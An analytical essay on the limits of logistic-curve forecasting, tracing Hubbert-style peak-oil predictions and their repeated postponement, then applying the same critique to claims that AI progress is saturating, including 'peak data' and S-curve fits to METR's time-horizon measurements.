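A line fitted to older points as well gives an even lower total. So a forecaster who repeats the exercise every few years will get a higher total and a later peak each time, even if nobody finds a new province or invents a new technique. This could explain much of why the forecast dates kept moving, since Brandt's results suggest that production in most regions declines more slowly than it grew.

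Supporters of linearization also tested the method. Resilience's *A Tale of Four Predictions* compares the lower 48 states with the North Sea, where companies used far better technology. Both regions peaked when they had produced about half of their estimated totals. A contributor to The Oil Drum, a website about oil depletion, had also taken American data up to 1970 and Russian data up to 1984, the halfway points, and predicted the later cumulative production of both regions. A forecaster has to estimate the total to identify the halfway point, so the choice of dates already relied on part of the answer.

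### A backtest in the Permian Basin

Nehring (2006), in *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-2*, ran a stricter test on the Permian Basin of west Texas and south-eastern New Mexico. He cut off the record at 1964, 1982 and 2000, and at each date used the discovery curve to estimate the URR and project output. He did everything twice, once with discoveries as companies had reported them and once after applying Hubbert's own correction for reserve growth:

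| Data up to | URR, reported discoveries (Gb) | URR, corrected discoveries (Gb) | Output forecast for 2000, reported (million barrels) | Output forecast for 2000, corrected (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 19 | 27.5 | 59 | 175 |
| 1982 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 119 | 175 |
| 2000 | 35.75 | 37.5 | none | none |

The basin produced 333 million barrels in 2000, 1.9 to 5.6 times the forecast amounts. By then operators had extracted 30.2 Gb, which exceeded three of the four earlier estimates of the basin's total eventual production. Annual output peaked in 1974 at 746 million barrels, whereas the better of the 1964 forecasts put the peak in 1970 at 583 million, and the other showed an immediate decline.

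The 1982 results are the most troubling for the method. By then the basin was eight years past its peak, output had fallen by a quarter and explorers were finding almost nothing. These were very clear signs that the curve was near its end, yet the projections for 2000 were too low by a factor of about two or three.

The basin's cumulative discoveries doubled between 1964 and 2000, from 17.6 to 35.2 Gb, but fields found after 1964 contributed only 1.6 Gb of the increase. Fields from before 1951 contributed 14.6 Gb, because operators kept raising their estimates of what those fields would yield. Hubbert's correction had allowed for some of this growth. It put the fields known in 1964 at 22.2 Gb, but by 2000 the figure for the same fields was 33.6 Gb.

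Hubbert's correction did work well for younger fields. Applied in 1982, it implied that the discoveries of 1971 to 1982 would grow from 333 to 727 million barrels, and by 2000 the corrected estimate was 793 million. Nehring also chose which basins to study, and one basin cannot show how well the method works on average. But the Permian was a major source of oil, supplying 17.7% of American crude in 2000, according to the last part of Nehring's series in the Oil & Gas Journal.

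### Adding more curves

When one logistic curve fits badly, a forecaster can add others. A multi-cycle fit treats cumulative production as the sum of several logistic curves, one for each wave of discovery or technique:

Q(t) = Q₁(t) + Q₂(t) + … + Qₙ(t)

The idea goes back to Hubbert's 1956 chart of Illinois oil production. He doubted that the state would have a fourth wave, but according to Boyle and Bentley it had a small fourth peak, apparently because of high oil prices in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

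Laherrère used several curves for any country that had explored in phases. In 2004 Imam and colleagues used a multi-cycle model to forecast that world output of conventional natural gas would peak in 2019. Total gas output has since risen above its 2019 level, but that total includes shale gas, which they left out of their forecast.

Multi-cycle fits describe past production well, partly because each extra logistic adds three parameters, so a four-wave fit has twelve. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, warns of "spurious precision", since nothing in the model explains why a wave should have a particular timing or size. The production record also doesn't show waves that have not begun. A multi-cycle estimate of total production therefore includes only the waves so far, and is right only if later ones are small.

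### The British review of 2009

Brandt's report and Sorrell and Speirs's were part of a large UK Energy Research Centre review of whether physical depletion would limit the supply of conventional oil before 2030. Sorrell and Speirs concluded that curve-fitting was more likely to underestimate the URR than to overestimate it, and had probably contributed to overly pessimistic forecasts. They did not recommend abandoning it, but wanted forecasters to use several methods together and acknowledge wider margins of error.

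Published estimates of the world's conventional URR had been rising for fifty years. By 2009 they ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 Gb, which left between 870 and 3,170 Gb still to produce. Varying the assumed URR and the rates of growth and decline put the peak between 2009 and 2031. A peak after 2030 required a high URR combined with either a steep decline afterwards or unusually slow growth in demand.

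This gave the pessimists some support. The review also found that around 100 fields supplied up to half of the world's oil. Most of the large fields were old, and many were already in decline. If companies can extract the remaining oil only slowly, production might peak well before oil in the ground runs short.

Brandt also thought that simple models, given a figure for the URR, can probably identify the decade of the peak but not its date. In his 2010 review he saw "no scientific justification" for naming a specific peak year with any of the models he had surveyed. Even the decade depends on having the right URR, and published estimates of it differed by a factor of two.

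### Refitting the world curve in 2018

Jones and Willms refitted Hubbert's curve to world oil production with sixty more years of data than he had in 1956. They used BP's output figures from 1965 to 2016 and an estimate of earlier production. Linearization gave a URR of 1,740 Gb and a growth rate r of 7.0%.

They preferred a method close to Hubbert's of 1962, which tries different ceilings until ln(K/Q − 1) falls in a straight line over time. They kept the K with the smallest squared errors, which was 1,922.5 Gb. The line started at 2.2305 in 1965 and fell by 0.0617 a year. The peak comes when the line reaches zero:

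years from 1965 to the peak = 2.2305 / 0.0617 = 36

So the fitted peak was in 2001, when the world had produced 961 Gb. The curve looked very good against the cumulative data, with a typical error of only about 20 Gb. But anyone who had checked the yearly figures would have seen that the fit was wrong:

| World total in 2016 | Fitted curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production (Gb) | 1,373 | 1,423 |
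| Output in the year (Gb) | 24.2 | 35.2 |

Cumulative production was only 4% above the curve, while output was 46% above it. On the curve, output had been falling for fifteen years.

The fit also implied that only 500 Gb remained to be produced, about fourteen years of output at the 2016 rate, while proved reserves stood at 1,707 Gb. Those reserves plus past output come to about 3,130 Gb, and Jones and Willms take the true URR to be larger still.

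The fit is right only if about 70% of the world's stated reserves are fictitious. If only half of them were, the URR would be about 2,280 Gb and the halfway point would have passed in about 2007, yet production had not peaked by 2016. If the stated reserves are accurate and nobody ever adds to them, the halfway point comes in about 2020.

Jones and Willms then tried a model in which reserves can grow. With R for proved reserves, their two equations amount to

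dQ/dt = ρQR

dR/dt = αR(1 − βR) − ρQR

In the model, output depends on past production, as in the logistic equation, and on the size of oil reserves. Reserves shrink by the amount produced and grow through discovery and better techniques, though the growth slows as reserves get larger. If α is zero, reserves cannot grow and the model becomes Hubbert's.

This model gave a URR of 5,484 Gb and an output peak in about 2052, at roughly 50 Gb a year. The total is nearly three times the logistic model's and the forecast peak is half a century later, though both models used largely the same record. They call the date a rough estimate and admit that the total may seem unjustifiably high. The model also relies on the official history of reserves, the figures that defenders of early peak dates distrust most.

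### The case for and against the forecasters

The energy analyst Michael Lynch accused the forecasters of replacing each failed date with a later one while keeping the same method. He also doubted that their curves described real countries. Brandt cites Lynch's count that, in one of Campbell's books, only 8 of the 51 countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had a bell-shaped curve. Brandt expected Campbell to dispute the count, and thought outsiders could not settle the matter because Campbell's data were proprietary.

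Forecasts normally change when new data arrive, but nearly all of these changes moved the peak later. If the method had been merely imprecise, some of the peaks should have come earlier than forecast. Lynch's complaint also has support from inside the industry. Richard Miller of BP unofficially modelled world output field by field and had to keep postponing his peak. He attributed this to companies developing their discoveries more slowly than he had assumed, and saw no need for major changes to his estimate of undiscovered oil.

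The case for the method is stronger than its failed dates suggest. Boyle and Bentley argue that companies usually develop large fields early, and that once discovery slows, smaller fields cannot make up for their decline. They count more than 60 of the 100 or so oil-producing countries as past their peak in conventional oil production. World discoveries peaked in the mid-1960s. By 2006, after 150 years of exploration, they totalled about 1,950 Gb, and new fields were adding less than 10 Gb a year, about a third of world consumption.

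They also think critics misread reserve growth, much of which comes from the caution built into American proved reserves rather than from better technology. Databases that start from proved plus probable reserves show much less growth. This is a fair point about American figures, but it does little to explain the Permian Basin, where operators went on to produce the oil. Sorrell and Speirs also found that global reserve growth was keeping pace with what the USGS had assumed in its much-criticised total of 3,345 Gb.

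Hallock, Wu and colleagues (2013), who in 2002 had forecast conventional oil output for 46 countries, argue that the wide range of estimates of ultimately recoverable oil left planners uncertain at best, and that at worst the optimistic estimates gave the world a false sense of security.

### OPEC's reserves

OPEC limited its members' output with quotas that depended partly on their reserves, which gave governments a reason to claim more oil. Several members raised their figures sharply, in what Campbell and Laherrère call the "quota wars", and Boyle and Bentley consider the increases arbitrary. PFC Energy, a consulting firm, compared industry databases with the published numbers and judged that the Middle East's proved plus probable reserves, which by definition should be larger than its proved reserves, were smaller than the official proved figure.

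Nobody outside the governments concerned could check this properly, and Sorrell and Speirs concluded that the available information was not enough to put strong limits on the true figure. The suspicion about reserves seems reasonable to me, but it gives much less support to the early peak dates. If reserves were overstated, less oil would remain than the official count. That cannot explain why output kept rising for more than a decade after the fitted peak, because operators measure output rather than estimate it.

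### Did conventional crude peak?

Most of the forecasts covered conventional oil, and their most serious defence is that conventional crude did level off from about 2005, as Campbell, Laherrère, Bentley and their colleagues argue. If so, Campbell and Laherrère's 1995 forecast was a good one, and the later growth in total oil production came from natural-gas liquids, heavy oil and tight oil.

A levelling-off would not confirm the rest of the curve, though, since under their method output declines after the peak. On a logistic curve with the growth rate of the 2018 refit, output is only 9% below its peak after ten years, but 30% below it after twenty. Flat output until 2015 would therefore have been weak evidence against a peak in 2005, while flat output until 2025 would be strong evidence against a logistic decline, whatever it implied about the ceiling. A plateau by itself would not prove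 that geology was responsible either, since OPEC can hold output back and new kinds of oil can replace conventional crude in the market.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as conventional oil. Campbell counts deep offshore and heavy oil separately, and Sorrell and Speirs think that some of the lowest totals come from too narrow a definition. Oil that needs new techniques tends to fall outside such a definition, so a forecaster can be right about the conventional peak while total output continues to grow. Brandt observes that modellers and economists often argue as if they were estimating the same quantity, although the modellers care about the depletion of conventional oil and the economists about the move to substitutes.

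The camps' estimates of the total for all kinds of oil are closer than their dispute suggests. Laherrère estimated about 3,000 Gb for all liquids, of which Boyle and Bentley guess that 2,000 Gb was conventional. Jones and Willms reached 3,130 Gb from past output and official reserves. Their logistic fit to the all-liquids record gave 1,922 Gb, more than a third below the estimate of Laherrère, one of the method's leading practitioners.

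## 1970 to 2026: how reserves and new techniques moved the peak

American oil is the clearest case of an S-curve whose ceiling moved, because the production figures are good and Hubbert committed himself to a specific figure for total production. After the 1970 peak, output fell much as he had expected, with some interruptions, and by 2008 it was about half its peak level. It then more than doubled in ten years and, according to Deming, passed the 1970 record in 2018.

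| Period | Crude output (million barrels a day) | Yearly rate (Gb) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| September 2026 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

The figures for 1970, 2008 and 2018 are Deming's, and those for later years come from the EIA. iDNES.cz's *ExxonMobil chce v roce 2027 těžit nejvíc ropy a plynu*, a Czech news report citing the agency, puts the September 2026 figure 4,000 barrels a day below the monthly record from October 2025. The agency's rougher weekly estimates have since gone higher, reaching 14.088 million barrels a day in the week to 27 November 2026, according to Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026).

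The date of the new record depends on which liquids one counts. The U.S. Department of Energy adds natural-gas liquids to crude. On that measure, the 1970 high was 11.3 million barrels a day, and output had already passed it by 2015, when it was above 12.5 million.

By the end of 2021 the country had produced 239 Gb of crude, 39 Gb more than the larger of Hubbert's two 1956 totals and 89 Gb more than the one he argued for. Deming also compares yearly output. The 4.5 Gb produced in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's lower curve showed for that year and more than six times what the upper one showed. Those ratios are so large because the new oil came when both curves had fallen almost to zero. Cumulative production is the fairer measure of the ceiling, and by 2021 it had exceeded the upper forecast by about 20%.

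It will end up more than 20% too low. Adding output since 2021 and the 46.0 Gb of proved reserves at the end of 2024 gives about 299 Gb. The US Department of the Interior had put the total at 300 Gb in 1956. Richard Gonzalez, the oil economist who disputed Hubbert's forecast in 1957, called that figure reasonable and added that it "may seem conservative in another 20 years". Deming complains that Hubbert was honoured and Gonzalez forgotten, though Gonzalez was closer. He was closer on the total, and he gave the right reasons for it, better techniques and new finds. But twenty years later, in 1977, output was falling and 300 Gb looked far too high. A logistic curve with that total would have peaked in about 1983, so Hubbert's forecast of the date was better.

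### Where the extra oil came from

Some of it came from fields that companies already knew in 1956. In the Permian Basin, for example, operators raised their estimates for fields found before 1951 by 14.6 Gb between 1964 and 2000. Much reserve growth of this kind comes from better recovery, so the two should not be added together.

A reservoir's natural pressure typically brings out 5 to 10% of the oil in place, according to Canuto and Mazza's *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2019). Injecting water or gas raises the share to between 15 and 40%, and further methods aim at about 60%. Hubbert believed that reservoirs in the United States outside Alaska had originally held 350 to 500 Gb, so each extra percentage point of recovery would add 3.5 to 5 Gb. Operators were recovering about a third in 1956. Raising that to 40% would add 23 to 33 Gb, roughly half of the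 50 Gb gap between Hubbert's lower and upper totals. Raising it to 60% would add around 100 Gb, but 60% is a target for old reservoirs that nobody has reached across the whole country.

Alaska's big fields were unknown in 1956. The state's output peaked at 2.0 million barrels a day in the 1980s, or about 0.7 Gb a year, according to the EIA (2026), and had fallen to about 0.42 million by 2025. If output fell at a steady percentage rate, Alaska produced about 14 Gb during the decline alone. The decline has stopped for now, and two new projects on the North Slope should raise the state's output by 6% in 2026 and 13% in 2027, to its highest level since 2014.

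Hubbert's total included 20 Gb of offshore oil, 13 Gb of it off Texas and Louisiana. Operators in the Gulf of Mexico have since moved into water far deeper than anyone could drill in 1956. The federal part of the Gulf produced about 2.2 million barrels a day in the first half of 2026, judging by the growth figures in EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). At that rate, 13 Gb would last sixteen years. Four projects that started up in 2025, three of them with floating production units, account for most of the latest increase.

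Horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing added the most oil. Fractured wells had produced roughly 12 Gb by early 2018, judging by the curve Theodore Modis fitted in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*. They produced about 2.6 Gb in 2018, and shale formations produced 3.0 Gb in 2024. At rates between those two, the seven years from 2018 through 2024 add 18 to 21 Gb. Shale also held about 28 Gb of proved reserves at the end of 2024. The total is close to 60 Gb, more than the country had produced from all types of rock by the time Hubbert gave his 1956 paper.

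New techniques revived the Permian Basin, an old oil region. Nehring's backtest ends in 2000, when the basin produced 333 million barrels, less than half of its 1974 peak. The backtest's highest estimate of the basin's total recoverable oil was 37.5 Gb. Operators had already extracted 30.2 Gb, which left 7.3 Gb by that estimate. The EIA expects the Permian region to average 6.8 million barrels a day in 2026, or 2.5 Gb over the year, more than three times the 1974 peak. At that rate, operators would extract 7.3 Gb in about three years.

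### How price turns into oil

The logistic equation has no term for the price of oil. Price affects how many wells companies drill and how much of the oil in the rock is worth producing.

In a March 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by the EIA, oil executives said they needed an average of $69 a barrel to cover their costs in the Midland Basin and $63 in the Delaware Basin, the two largest parts of the Permian. American crude averaged $65 in 2025, enough for the average project in the Delaware but not in the Midland. It averaged $84 in the first eight months of 2026, enough for both, although the rock had not changed. Costs vary by company, so a fall in price does not stop all drilling at once. ExxonMobil can cover its costs in the Permian at under $35, according to Bloomberg's account in iDNES.cz.

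The year 2026 came close to being an experiment on how price affects oil output. In January the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast that American crude would cost $52 a barrel in 2026 and $50 in 2027. At those prices, the EIA (2026) explained in an accompanying article, slower drilling would outweigh improvements in wells, so output would slip slightly in 2026 and fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. Then war in the Middle East closed off much of the oil that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and at the worst point, in May, producers there had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day. By October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) was forecasting an oil price of $84 and American output of 14.3 million barrels a day for 2027.

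The agency raised its forecast for the same year by a million barrels a day, or 7.5%, within nine months. The later price is more than 50% higher than the earlier one. The two prices are for different grades of crude, but the grades usually differ by only a few dollars. Output therefore responds to price, but much less than proportionally. Some of the revision may also come from better wells. If the January forecast had been right, American output would have fallen in 2026 and 2027 with no change in the amount of oil underground.

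U.S. oil output reached a monthly peak of 12.8 million barrels a day in January 2020. Then the pandemic cut demand, and on 20 April the price of an oil futures contract fell below zero because traders had nowhere to store the oil. Output for the year fell by 8%, the largest annual drop in the EIA's records. *U.S. crude oil production fell by 8% in 2020* (EIA, 2021) attributes the drop to reduced drilling at low prices. ExxonMobil kept investing while many of its rivals cut their spending. Investment decisions affect output for years, so a temporary dip in drilling can look like a lasting bend in the curve.

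Price alone does not explain the changes in output, however. Oil prices rose several-fold in the 1970s and companies drilled many more wells, yet output in the lower 48 states kept falling. High prices paid for many poor wells because nobody yet had a cheap way to get oil out of shale. When prices rose in the 2000s and 2010s, companies could spend the money on long horizontal wells, which did extract that oil. A ceiling estimated in the 1970s could thus seem to hold even at high prices, although it had been tested only with the techniques of the time.

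### Natural gas

Hubbert's gas forecast was less accurate than his oil forecast. The 1973 peak in U.S. gas production came close to the date he predicted, but at 22.6 trillion cubic feet a year it was well above his predicted maximum of 14 trillion. His estimate of total recoverable gas, 850 trillion cubic feet, was also too low.

The country had produced about 130 trillion cubic feet of gas when Hubbert wrote. If output rose steadily from 10 trillion in 1956 to the 1973 peak, operators had extracted roughly 420 trillion by then. Another 430 trillion would have lasted nineteen years at the peak rate. In September 2026, American wells produced 139 billion cubic feet a day, a rate of about 51 trillion a year, which is more than three times the 14 trillion that Hubbert thought was the maximum possible. The comparison is inexact because the monthly figure probably includes gas that operators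 pump back underground, which the older figures leave out, but no plausible adjustment would bring 51 trillion close to 14 trillion.

Shale was again the main cause. The gas estimates also show that Hubbert's later methods did not solve the problem. In 1982 he used different techniques to estimate the total, and the largest result was 989 trillion cubic feet. About 420 trillion had been produced by 1973, which left about 570 trillion, or eleven years of output at the 2026 rate.

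### Did Hubbert forecast only conventional oil?

Hubbert's defenders say that he never forecast tight oil, and his 1956 totals covered only oil that the methods of the time could produce. They therefore see the shale boom as a separate event and think the original forecast still stands.

Fractured shale wells had produced some 22 to 24 Gb by the end of 2021, so about 216 Gb of the 239 Gb total came from other wells. That is above Hubbert's upper estimate of 200 Gb and well above the 150 to 170 Gb he preferred for most of his career. Excluding Alaska, which accounts for at least 14 Gb, brings the figure close to 200 Gb, and conventional wells have kept producing since. The defence therefore holds only for Hubbert's upper estimate, and only if both shale and Alaska are excluded. By 1967, according to Deming, Hubbert maintained that the country's total would not exceed 200 Gb.

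Conventional output after 2008 is harder to reconcile with the defence. In 2024 the United States produced 4.8 Gb, of which shale formations supplied 3.0 Gb. The remaining 1.8 Gb or so is as much as the whole country produced in 2008, when shale contributed little. On the bell curve, conventional output should have kept declining over those sixteen years, but it barely fell.

Modis compares fracking to a biological mutation, a new species growing into its own niche, and fits separate logistic curves to oil from fracked and traditional wells. The curve for traditional oil peaks in 1976, but actual output rose above it between 2012 and 2017. Modis suggests that an old industry redoubles its efforts when a new one threatens it, and he thought the decline in traditional output had resumed by 2018.

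The paper is dated 2024, but its data end in May 2018, so output since then is a fair test of its curve. Modis put traditional output at 1.70 Gb for 2018, 1.08 Gb for 2020 and 0.86 Gb for 2025. Actual output in 2024 was 1.8 Gb, twice what the curve predicted. The two sets of figures may classify some wells differently, but that could hardly explain a twofold gap. Investment was still going into old fields, deep water and Alaska, and a curve fitted to a century of data gave too much weight to the decline before 2008.

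Defending Hubbert's forecast by excluding each new source of oil from the comparison also makes the forecast less useful. In April 1977 President Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out". Policy-makers wanted to know how much oil the country would produce from any kind of rock.

### Adding a curve for shale

When a second wave of production makes a single bell curve fail, the natural remedy is to add another curve. In 2019, Canuto and Mazza fitted two logistic curves to American oil output since 1860, one to the record up to about 2005 and the other to what remained from 2000 onwards after subtracting the first.

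The first curve has a ceiling of 230 Gb and a peak in 1976, like Modis's, and passes 200 Gb in about 2010. The stated statistical error on each of its parameters is less than 0.5%, or about 1 Gb for the ceiling, which is far too small. Before the final fit, Canuto and Mazza had quickly estimated the ceiling at 250 Gb by reading the peak date off the data and doubling the cumulative production at that point. The two estimates differ by about seventeen times the stated error. Canuto and Mazza acknowledge that the gaps between the curve and the data look more like a fault in the model than measurement error.

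The shale curve was harder because output was still rising and had no peak to read off. Here they used the earlier inflection, on the way up, which a logistic passes 1.32/r years before its peak. They guessed that it had come in 2018, which was the last full year before they wrote. They then needed r, and they got it from the time output had taken to climb to its 2018 level from half of it. This was about 2.9 years, which gives r = 0.333, so

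years from 2018 to the peak = 1.32 / 0.333 = 4

The initial estimate put the peak in 2022, with a ceiling of 48 Gb. A least-squares fit then adjusted all three parameters, giving an earlier peak in mid-2020, with r = 0.285 and a ceiling of 46 Gb. The researchers attributed the shift to a small peak in about 2015, which they thought might hide another logistic curve, and wrote that only future production could confirm or contradict the result.

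In a rising series, the point of fastest growth can be identified only after growth slows. Guessing that this point was 2018, the latest year, assumed that a slowdown was about to begin. The least-squares fit could move away from that guess, but it gave an even earlier peak.

Modis's separate fit for fracked oil gave much the same answer, with a midpoint in February 2021. The forecasts below combine each pair of curves. The first column follows from Canuto and Mazza's published parameters, and all figures are in millions of barrels a day:

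| Year | Canuto and Mazza | Modis | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 2025 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 13.7 |
| 2026 | 6.5 | not given | 13.9 (EIA forecast) |

Both forecasts for 2020 were within 2% of actual output, but the match was a coincidence, because a collapse in demand had caused output to fall. Output fell again in 2021, and by the end of that year two years of decline seemed to confirm that shale had peaked on schedule. Five years after the supposed peak, output was more than 70% above both forecasts, and in 2026 it should be more than twice the level that Canuto and Mazza's curves imply.

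The ceilings were also too low. Modis's yearly forecasts imply a total of about 40 Gb for fracked oil, and Canuto and Mazza's figure is 46 Gb. Production up to 2024 plus proved reserves already comes to about 60 Gb, not counting future finds.

Modis gave the shale ceiling a margin of 30% either way and allowed the midpoint to be off by a year and a half. With both errors at their limits, the curve would give about 3.3 Gb of fracked oil for 2025, enough to cover shale output at the 2024 level. His margin for this young curve was therefore roughly adequate, but only at its limit. His 2.8% margin for the old curve was too small. A hundred years of data made that curve look certain, but could not show whether companies would keep finding ways to maintain production in old regions.

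A second curve still describes the past reasonably well, and its growth rate, five times higher than the first curve's, shows how shale differs from what came before. As a forecast, it has the same weakness as the first curve because its ceiling also depends on price and technique, and it is based on less data. Shale output may well peak soon, since the monthly figures for October 2025 and September 2026 are almost identical and an early end to the Middle East conflict would lower prices. The logistic fits of 2018 and 2019 are not evidence that a peak is near, because they placed the peak just before the industry grew by another fifth.

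### Did the curves predict anything?

Deming argues that Hubbert's totals were wrong and that his method was unsound from the start. Hubbert had long accepted that a resource's output might peak more than once. If so, Deming argues, nobody can know that a peak is the last one, so a single curve cannot measure how much of the resource remains. In Deming's view, the match between Hubbert's forecast and the 1970 peak was a short-term success that people mistook for proof. The US National Academy of Sciences even called the theory a "mathematical proof" in a tribute after Hubbert's death.

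The argument is sound about the ceiling, because a production record cannot rule out another wave, as Illinois had shown. Deming supports it by quoting the geologist A. I. Levorsen, who said at the 1949 United Nations conference that estimates of undiscovered oil "merely reflect the state of technical development and geological understanding" of their time. Levorsen expected the estimates to keep rising as ideas developed. Hubbert dismissed his view of undiscovered oil as "essentially metaphysical", because the amount of oil in the ground does not depend on anyone's opinion. Hubbert was right about the total oil in place, but his curves used the recoverable amount, which Levorsen was right about.

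Deming overstates the case when he concludes that a single curve had little or no predictive value. Hubbert's upper curve gave the right year for the peak, and thirty years later output was still only about a third above the curve. Someone who used it in 1970 to plan for the next thirty years would have done better than someone who relied on the Geological Survey's estimate of 590 Gb. Because a second peak is possible, the forecast can be trusted only until some new technique starts to spread, and the curve cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

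Deming also blames Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert was a leading member of the technocracy movement, whose members wanted engineers to run the economy and thought the price system obsolete. This may help explain why he paid so little attention to price, but his politics don't affect whether his curves were right. Deming also has strong political views, and blames false fears of scarcity for wasted spending on alternatives to oil.

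Deming's best example is the output of anthracite, a hard coal, in Pennsylvania. It rose and fell in nearly the symmetric bell that Hubbert's method assumes, according to a 1998 paper by McCabe that Deming cites. But Pennsylvania still has anthracite. Production fell because customers stopped buying it, and someone who estimated the URR from that curve would have mistaken a loss of demand for depletion.

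## 2024 to 2026: saturation claims about AI

### Peak data

The AI claim most similar to the peak-oil argument came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In December 2024 he said at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that the field had "achieved peak data". Developers had improved language models by training them on ever more text, most of it from the internet. Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel and expected this kind of training to end because there is only one internet.

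*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, had already estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would have trained on all of it between 2026 and 2032. As with oil, the date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. If training sets double every year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 3.3 years longer.

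In the first version of the paper, in 2022, the institute predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It changed its estimate partly because filtered web pages had proved as useful as carefully chosen sources, and because models can learn from the same text more than once. This resembles reserve growth in an old oil field, since developers had learned to use more of the internet even though it had not suddenly become much larger.

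Unlike burning oil, training on a text does not use it up, so "peak data" can only mean that the supply of new text no longer keeps up with developers' demand. Sutskever did not claim that AI progress would stop. He named synthetic data, AI agents and extra computation when a model answers as possible successors, much as Hubbert had expected nuclear power to take over from oil.

OpenAI had already released one successor, o1-preview, in September 2024. It was the company's first model trained specifically to reason through a problem in many steps. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The attempts serve as new training data. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, so it replaces human text much better in some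 fields than in others.

Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal records at Anthropic, a leading AI company, for signs of a data shortage. It saw no limit in data, computing power or algorithms that would stop progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said it had no confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

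### METR's time horizons

Most of the argument about saturation since then concerns a single series of measurements, which METR introduced in a 2025 paper. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, in most cases by timing people who completed it. They then had AI models attempt the tasks. For each model they fitted a curve to its chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

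p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. This curve is also a logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, so it doesn't show whether the horizon itself follows an S-curve over the years. Kwa and colleagues found that h grew roughly exponentially with release date from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days.

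A horizon has no maximum, unlike most AI test scores. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four charts in which the management professor Ethan Mollick had drawn exponential curves through percentage scores. One showed GDPval, a test on tasks from many occupations. Its curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would pass 100% by late April. Splained is right that an exponential cannot describe a percentage for long. But the article also concludes that the charts are evidence of slowing progress in AI. That doesn't follow, because the 100% ceiling is a limit of the test, and a model with a perfect score can still improve at things the test leaves out.

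Splained also suspects that longer horizons may just reflect AI systems that run for longer. METR's paper has some evidence against this, since most of the models METR tested stopped improving long before they had used up the computation they were allowed.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own data to argue that the steepest growth was over. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the horizon h to the release date d:

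h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and the date of the rise. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

The same points can give both an exponential and an S-curve past its midpoint because the two fits measure error differently. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve puts each model at twice its true horizon, the squared error is about 80 for GPT-4o, whose horizon is about 9 minutes, and almost 19,000 for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are equal.

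On the raw scale, the models before late 2024 hardly affect the fit, and the horizons of the later ones rose in a nearly straight line. A logistic curve is straightest at its inflection point, so a logistic fit to nearly straight data tends to put the inflection in the middle. The middle of the stretch from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 28 May 2025, nine days before the paper's inflection date.

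Ge and colleagues reported the mean squared error of five curves on the horizons they were fitted to. The last column below takes the square root, which gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Raw horizons | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base times reasoning, both S-curves | Success on tasks | 203.69 | 14 |
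| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base times reasoning, flexible splines | Success on tasks | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base times reasoning, both exponentials | Success on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The gap between errors of 27 and 340 is weak evidence. The single S-curve is the only curve that was fitted by minimising the error reported in the table, and it has three parameters where METR's exponential has two. All the errors are also in-sample, so none of the curves was tested on AI models left out of its fit. Ge and colleagues admit all of this and say the comparison is not fair.

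### Base ability times reasoning

They had a second argument, which doesn't rest on the single S-curve. It splits a model's ability into two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The first, b, is the base model's ability, which grew as developers used more data and larger models. The second, r, is the quality of reasoning training, and counts only for models that have it. If both follow S-curves, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base models were slowing down, so the total looked like one continuous exponential. Growth would end soon after June 2026 unless another technology with an equally large effect arrived.

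This resembles a multi-cycle fit for oil, except that the waves are multiplied instead of added. Like the oil fit, it leaves out any wave that has not begun, just as an early fit for Illinois would have left out the state's second wave. Ge and colleagues say that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough, and they leave that question to others.

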